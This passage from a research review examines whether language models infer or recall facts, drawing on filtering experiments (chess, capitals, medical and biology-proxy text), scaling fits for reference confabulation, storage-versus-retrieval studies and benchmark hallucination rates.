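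A stricter test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, but a different one legal in each. The model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million. Models of the same sizes trained on the full data scored 93% and 97%. The gap shrank from 29 to 19 percentage points but grew from 2.0 to 2.2 in log odds. Whether filtering appears to become more or less effective with scale can therefore depend on the measure.

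Training a chess model on replies to one kind of check did not improve its replies to another. After further training on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block, the model's probability of making a legal reply to such checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same change as after training on ordinary moves.

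Experiments on grammar give similar evidence that models can infer rules. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed particular grammatical constructions from the training text and found that the models still handled them well. But transformers generalised no better than LSTMs, an older type of network, even though the transformers had a lower test loss. A model that predicts text better therefore does not always infer more. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence for a grammatical rule had no consistent effect on either type of network. It cautions that the remaining sentences may still have contained important clues.

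### Capitals in 7-billion-parameter models

Many different sentences provide evidence for a rule of grammar or chess, but a country's capital is a single fact for which the rest of the text may give only indirect evidence. Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text with all, 30% or none of the capital targets, using two random seeds for each. On 816 prompts, they measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer among 102 options, so guessing would score about 1%.

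The models with all the targets ended at 0.33 and 0.39. Those with none stayed below 0.20, the level Marosi and Antal used to mark the skill as acquired. The paper does not give exact scores for the models with no targets, but their log odds differed from those of the models with 30% of the targets by a root mean square of 0.43, or a factor of about 1.5 in the odds. Removing the last 30% of the targets therefore did fairly little further damage.

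The formula predicted the log odds of the models trained on 30% of the targets to within 0.14. That error is less than half the difference between the two seeds' measured shifts, and much smaller than the error of 0.61 when τ is set to zero. At the lowest background losses, however, one seed's model did almost as badly as if the rest of the data had given no support. This test is much weaker than the one in chess because it used two seeds and only one share of targets between none and all.

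Capitals still appeared in the inputs, so the facts were not entirely withheld. The training program ignored a capital as a target only if it came within 128 tokens after the country's name. In "Paris is the capital of France", the capital comes first, so the model could still learn to predict "France" from "Paris". All the models also kept the targets that teach which country a city is in. The models without capital targets may therefore have learned many of the facts in reverse, or guessed a country's best-known city. They would probably have done worse if every statement of a country's capital had been removed.

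When Marosi and Antal restored withheld targets late in training, models usually learned the skill from a small fraction of the data they would have needed from scratch. This is further evidence that the models had already learned part of the skill.

### Removing whole topics

Developers usually filter documents rather than single targets. Marosi and Antal also did this for astronomy, the programming language Rust and text in Chinese, removing every document that their labels assigned to the topic. They then tested the models on held-out documents about the topic, counting how often the model's top prediction was right for tokens that require knowledge of it. The table compares the smallest and largest models in this experiment:

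| Topic removed | Parameters | Filtered accuracy (%) | Unfiltered accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 20 million | 21.7 | 32.4 | 10.7 |
| Astronomy | 300 million | 33.4 | 45.9 | 12.5 |
| Rust | 20 million | 38.8 | 58.9 | 20.1 |
| Rust | 300 million | 45.3 | 69.9 | 24.6 |
| Chinese | 20 million | 26.7 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| Chinese | 300 million | 34.1 | 42.7 | 8.6 |

The larger filtered models did better on all three topics, but the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew. On astronomy and Chinese, the filtered model with 300 million parameters slightly outperformed the unfiltered model with 20 million. Measured in log odds, the astronomy gap hardly changed (0.55 and 0.53), while the gaps on the other two topics still grew.

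Some of the improvement may come from clues in the test documents rather than from inferred knowledge, since a better model can make more use of the preceding sentences to predict the next term. Some may also come from passing mentions of a topic in other documents, which the labels miss and from which a larger model may learn more.

At 7 billion parameters, the filtered model, trained with 3% of the Rust text left in, predicted 52% of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. The Rust functions it wrote compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Although programming languages have a lot in common, what the model learned from the others did not close these gaps.

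### Medical text at different scales

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve general biology. The first of their three methods removed whole documents. The second, like target thinning, left medical tokens in the text but never trained the model to predict them. The third also never trained the model to predict these tokens, but replaced them with a placeholder so that the model could not use them as context.

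Rathi and Radford estimated how many times more computation a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. This ratio grew with model size, reaching about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders for the largest model. They concluded from this trend that filtering becomes more effective with scale.

The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as a power law in training computation, as the unfiltered models' loss did, but with a smaller exponent. If the exponent were half as large, for example, training a filtered model with a hundred times more computation would still lower its loss, but the ratio of its computation to that of an unfiltered model with the same loss would grow tenfold. This is one of the few direct measurements of how loss on a withheld subject scales.

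The 7,000-fold ratio in computation corresponds to a much smaller gap in loss. If loss fell as the 0.05 power of computation, a model trained with 7,000 times less computation would have a loss about 56% higher. The estimate may also involve extrapolation, because the matching unfiltered model would have only about 20 million parameters, fewer than any model in the main series. This figure assumes compute-optimal training, in which computation grows roughly as the square of model size.

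Lower loss did not give the models much usable medical knowledge. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Rathi and Radford could not compare exam scores across sizes, because even their smaller unfiltered models were too weak.

Marosi and Antal argue that falling corpus support explains the trend. As a model makes more general progress, the rest of the data makes up for less of what is missing. This explanation fits the medical results, but they did not measure τ for medicine. Under their account, the gap widens with scale because larger models make more of this progress, so two models of different sizes at the same background loss should have about the same gap.

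The filtered models may instead have improved by learning from medical text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford's classifier found medical tokens in 77% of all documents, including many that document filtering would keep. When they added random errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A larger model might learn more from the medical text that remains, and they warn that the trend could reverse if sufficiently capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

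### Precise facts about hazardous biology

Filtering may work best on precise facts that appear in few documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filters targeted biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data.

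The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On the stand-in questions, they scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but shortcuts can make these easy to answer. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, though some shortcuts may remain.

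The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they were missing the facts themselves, not the ability to use them. As the models improved in general, they had learned to understand biology text but had not learned what the missing documents said.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for this kind of knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They say filtering has been less successful at preventing tendencies such as writing toxic text, which don't require precise knowledge. This agrees with the theory that a model can infer facts that follow a pattern but not arbitrary ones.

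Larger models might still score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, with far less training than leading models receive, and they call for research on how the effect changes with scale. A useful follow-up would train models of several sizes on the same filtered data and separately score two kinds of questions, those whose answers follow from the remaining biology and those whose answers depend on an arbitrary detail. If larger models improved only on the first kind, inference would be the likely reason. If they improved equally on both, the filter probably missed some of the text it was meant to remove.

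## Recall and inference in released models

Unlike researchers who withhold data from training, people who test a released model usually do not know what its training data left out, because developers rarely disclose that data in full. If the model gives the right native language for a little-known actor, it may have inferred the language from other facts, or an article about the actor in its training data may have stated it. A rise in accuracy with model size is therefore weak evidence that larger models infer more.

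### Guessing from names

The problem dates back to early studies of facts in language models. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which a model fills in the missing word of a factual sentence. One of the models tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to predict hidden words. Its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have seen some of the test sentences. But in one comparison the original version of ELMo, an earlier model, did nearly as well without training on Wikipedia.

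Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that BERT was guessing from people's names. When they asked it for the native languages of French-speaking actors, it answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. Its correct answer for Marais is therefore weak evidence that it had learned anything about him.

To measure the effect, they removed questions from LAMA if the name contained the answer, as in "Who makes the Fiat Multipla?", or if BERT itself associated part of a person's name with the right language, city or country. The smaller version of BERT got 29.2% of the original questions right, but only 20.2% of those that remained. The score of a variant that received a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of each name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

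The nine-point drop is only a rough measure of guessing, because BERT may have memorized some of the removed facts that it could also guess, and may have guessed some of the remaining answers from other clues. *BERT-kNN* (2020) went further and concluded that BERT's knowledge is mainly guesswork, because BERT could not recall facts that a search of Wikipedia found.

Lu and colleagues measured the same kind of guessing on the company register, but tested companies they had withheld from training. With BERT, nobody can tell which correct answers the model inferred from the name and which it recalled from an article.

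### Recalling scholarly references

A test of recall should use facts that are hard to guess. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used scholarly references, because knowing a field well isn't enough to work out a particular paper's exact title, authors, year and journal. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", and received 8,913 in total. SourceVerify, an automated service, checked each reference against online databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Each reference's quality, from 0 to 1, is the product of these two scores.

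For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. By this formula, a model ten times larger would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.81, and a topic ten times more common would raise it to 0.61.

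Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Smith and colleagues report that the figure rises to between 74% and 94% within individual families of models. These higher figures seem to come from fitting each model's average score against its size, with only three to six models per family. Averaging removes the variation between topics, so a fairer comparison is with the equivalent figure for all 16 models, which is 79%.

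Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 referenced correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The smallest Llama mostly fabricated references that followed a template. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so he had a financial interest in how well it appeared to work. His co-authors therefore ran the comparison with human reviewers, who agreed with the service on 94% of ratings. The service never accepted a reference that the reviewers judged to be fake, though it rejected some real ones.

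### How a sigmoid fits with a power law

Quality follows an S-shaped curve here, whereas pre-training loss follows a power law. The two are compatible. Suppose that the sigmoid described the probability q that a model gives to the right answer. The odds, q/(1 − q), would then grow as P^0.64, where 0.64 is 1.48 divided by ln 10, and the loss would be

−ln q = ln(1 + c/P^0.64),

where c is smaller for more common topics. Once the model is nearly always right, this is almost equal to c/P^0.64, which is an ordinary power law. For a fact to which the model at first gives a probability of 10%, the formula predicts:

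| Model size | Probability of the right answer | Loss (nats) | Previous loss divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | – |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.2 |

The last column approaches 4.4, whereas under a pure power law it would be constant. The loss on this one fact therefore curves at first on logarithmic axes and then straightens.

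The average loss over many facts can follow a power law over a wider range, much as in Hutter's theory, because small models already learn the common facts, while the loss on rare facts starts to fall only in large models.

This is only an illustration, because the quality score is not a probability and Smith and colleagues did not measure loss. They chose the sigmoid partly because it keeps the score between 0 and 1, and they accept that other curves might fit. For facts a model has to infer, the loss floor would also lower the curve's maximum.

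### What topic frequency cannot show

OpenAlex counts works that mention a topic in their title or abstract. This count does not measure how often any particular reference appeared in a model's training data, which each developer selects differently. It also combines the number of facts about a topic with how often texts repeat each one, and Smith and colleagues could not separate the two.

Topics also differ in how many acceptable answers they have. OpenAlex lists 8.5 million works on health, from which a model can choose the ten it remembers best, but only 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Scores on narrow topics may therefore be low partly because the question is harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43 on the rural topic and 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic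 would take about 50 trillion parameters (the rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion). Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the models in the fit and assume that the shortage of right answers does not matter.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used a different proxy, the frequency of country names in a general collection of text. They gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Most models gave the remembered answer more often for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect did not appear in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models may have trained on so much text that they knew even the rarer countries well, or the proxy may not match their training data, which is not public.

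Even a perfect count would not distinguish recall from inference, because a topic with more text gives a model both more chances to memorise each fact and more related facts from which to infer it. To separate recall from inference, researchers would have to vary the chances to memorise a fact and the number of related facts independently in training.

### Knowledge and language skill

Scores for factual knowledge depend more on model size than scores for some other abilities do. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters and fitted straight lines to their scores against the natural logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.059 for factual knowledge and 0.029 for linguistic competence, which covers vocabulary, grammar and the meaning of sentences. Doubling a model's size added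 about four percentage points to the first score and two to the second. Size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge and about half in linguistic competence.

The slopes are hard to compare because the tests have different ranges. Several of the linguistic tests offer only two choices, and even the smallest model averaged 57% on them. A third group of tests, most of which supply the relevant passage, is more informative. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters scored highest on these, at 80%, ahead of two models with 32 billion at 70% and 73%. Size seems to help more when a model has to supply facts itself than when it has to use a passage it is given. The facts it supplies could be inferred as well as remembered, since the factual tests do not separate the two.

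### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish missing facts from inaccessible ones, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave each model the article's text up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the next fact. A fact counted as stored if the model was right most of the time on either task. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in reverse. A fact counted as known only if the model was right most of the time on every question.

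By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and similar models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to retrieve 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason in writing first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while retrieval failures became more common.

An article's popularity affected retrieval much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Without written reasoning, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-read articles and 85% of those from the most-read. Some of the errors on rare topics in Smith and colleagues' test may therefore concern references that the models had stored but failed to recall.

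Calderon and colleagues also checked whether reasoning helped models answer questions about facts they had apparently not stored, which might be inference. Written reasoning let models designed to reason answer questions about 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps with retrieval, at least for these questions. It is weak evidence about inference in general, because the researchers deliberately picked facts that are hard to guess.

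The storage test may also count inferred facts as stored. A model can still infer facts implicitly when written reasoning is switched off, and each model had about a hundred words of the article to infer from. So the figures of 95% to 98% are best read as an upper estimate of what the models had stored.

Another approach is to give the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying the first token of the answer raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 24% to 53% for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and from 83% to 92% for one with 27 billion. The larger model gained fewer points because it had fewer errors to correct, but the hint removed a larger share of them (54%, compared with 38% for the smaller model).

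But a hint also makes guessing easier. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) gave models the first letter or character of words that they had failed to produce in 21 attempts, and the models then produced some of those words. The paper cautions that a model may have retrieved the word, or may have searched for one that fits both the definition and the hint.

### How often models guess

A model that does not know an answer can guess or decline, and current models differ enormously in which they do. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

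incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

Among the questions that a model did not get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer. Rates from autumn 2026 include:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
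| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

These rates are a poor guide to how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often but ranks just below Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy at 79%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of only 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy from the test and added new ones, so the 51% is not comparable with the rates in the table.

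Differences in how often models guess distort comparisons of their accuracy. Suppose two models can each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and each would be right on a fifth of its guesses about the rest. The first guesses on all 50 of the rest, gets 10 right and scores 60%. The second guesses on only five, gets one right and scores 51%, nine points lower only because it guesses less often.

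The second model makes inference harder to study because it may have inferred many answers with moderate confidence and then declined to give them. Declining can be better for users, and it lets a model avoid the errors covered by Kalai and colleagues' bounds, but it hides what the model could infer. Researchers can require an answer to every question, or measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer when the developer makes it available.

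### Three ways to rule out recall

One remedy is to search the training data, which is possible for open models such as OLMo. But it is hard to establish that no text in the data states a given fact. A search for two names will miss a sentence that uses a pronoun for one of them, and it may miss a translation or a table. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that modern training corpora are so large that it is nearly impossible to estimate a model's exposure to a given fact, even when the data is public. Still, searching lets researchers study what a model inferred from its own pre-training.

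Facts that arose after the training cutoff are easier to find and can also be used to test closed models. For example, a model whose training data ended before the 2026 World Cup final could not have learned that Spain beat Argentina. But naming Spain would be a forecast, which has its own loss floor because the outcome was still open. Other new facts barely test a model because last year's answer is still right. Old facts that became public only after the cutoff, such as the contents of a newly opened archive, would be a better match for the facts that researchers withhold in experiments. In every case, researchers must switch off web search and make sure that no later stage of training included newer text.

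The third option is to invent the entities. Davidson and colleagues wrote 150 invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for an imaginary disease. They fine-tuned eight open models, from four families and with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer, and the training loss curve did not show this gap. A yes-or-no question can therefore detect a fact that an open question would miss.

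This experiment excludes recall from pre-training, but every fact it tests appears explicitly in the fine-tuning data. To measure inference, researchers have to leave some facts out of that data, as in the experiments with relabelled relations and hidden cities. Results from such experiments may not apply to pre-training.

Davidson and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts that are hard or impossible to infer. They asked for winning lottery numbers, basketball scores and stock prices from 2002 to 2024. The models generally did better on recent years and on subjects with more coverage, but none was reliable at both producing and checking lottery numbers for any year. Because lottery numbers follow no pattern, any success above chance must be recall. Correct stock prices are weaker evidence of recall, since a model could estimate a closing price from prices on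 nearby days.

Invented names could provide the opposite control, a measure of guessing without recall. Researchers could do this without training a model, by asking a released one for the native languages of real actors and of invented people with similar names. If it answered Italian equally often for both groups, its correct answers about the real actors would be no evidence that it had learned anything about them. If it answered Italian more often for the real actors, the difference would have to come from something it had learned about them, though that could be either their native language or other facts that point to it.
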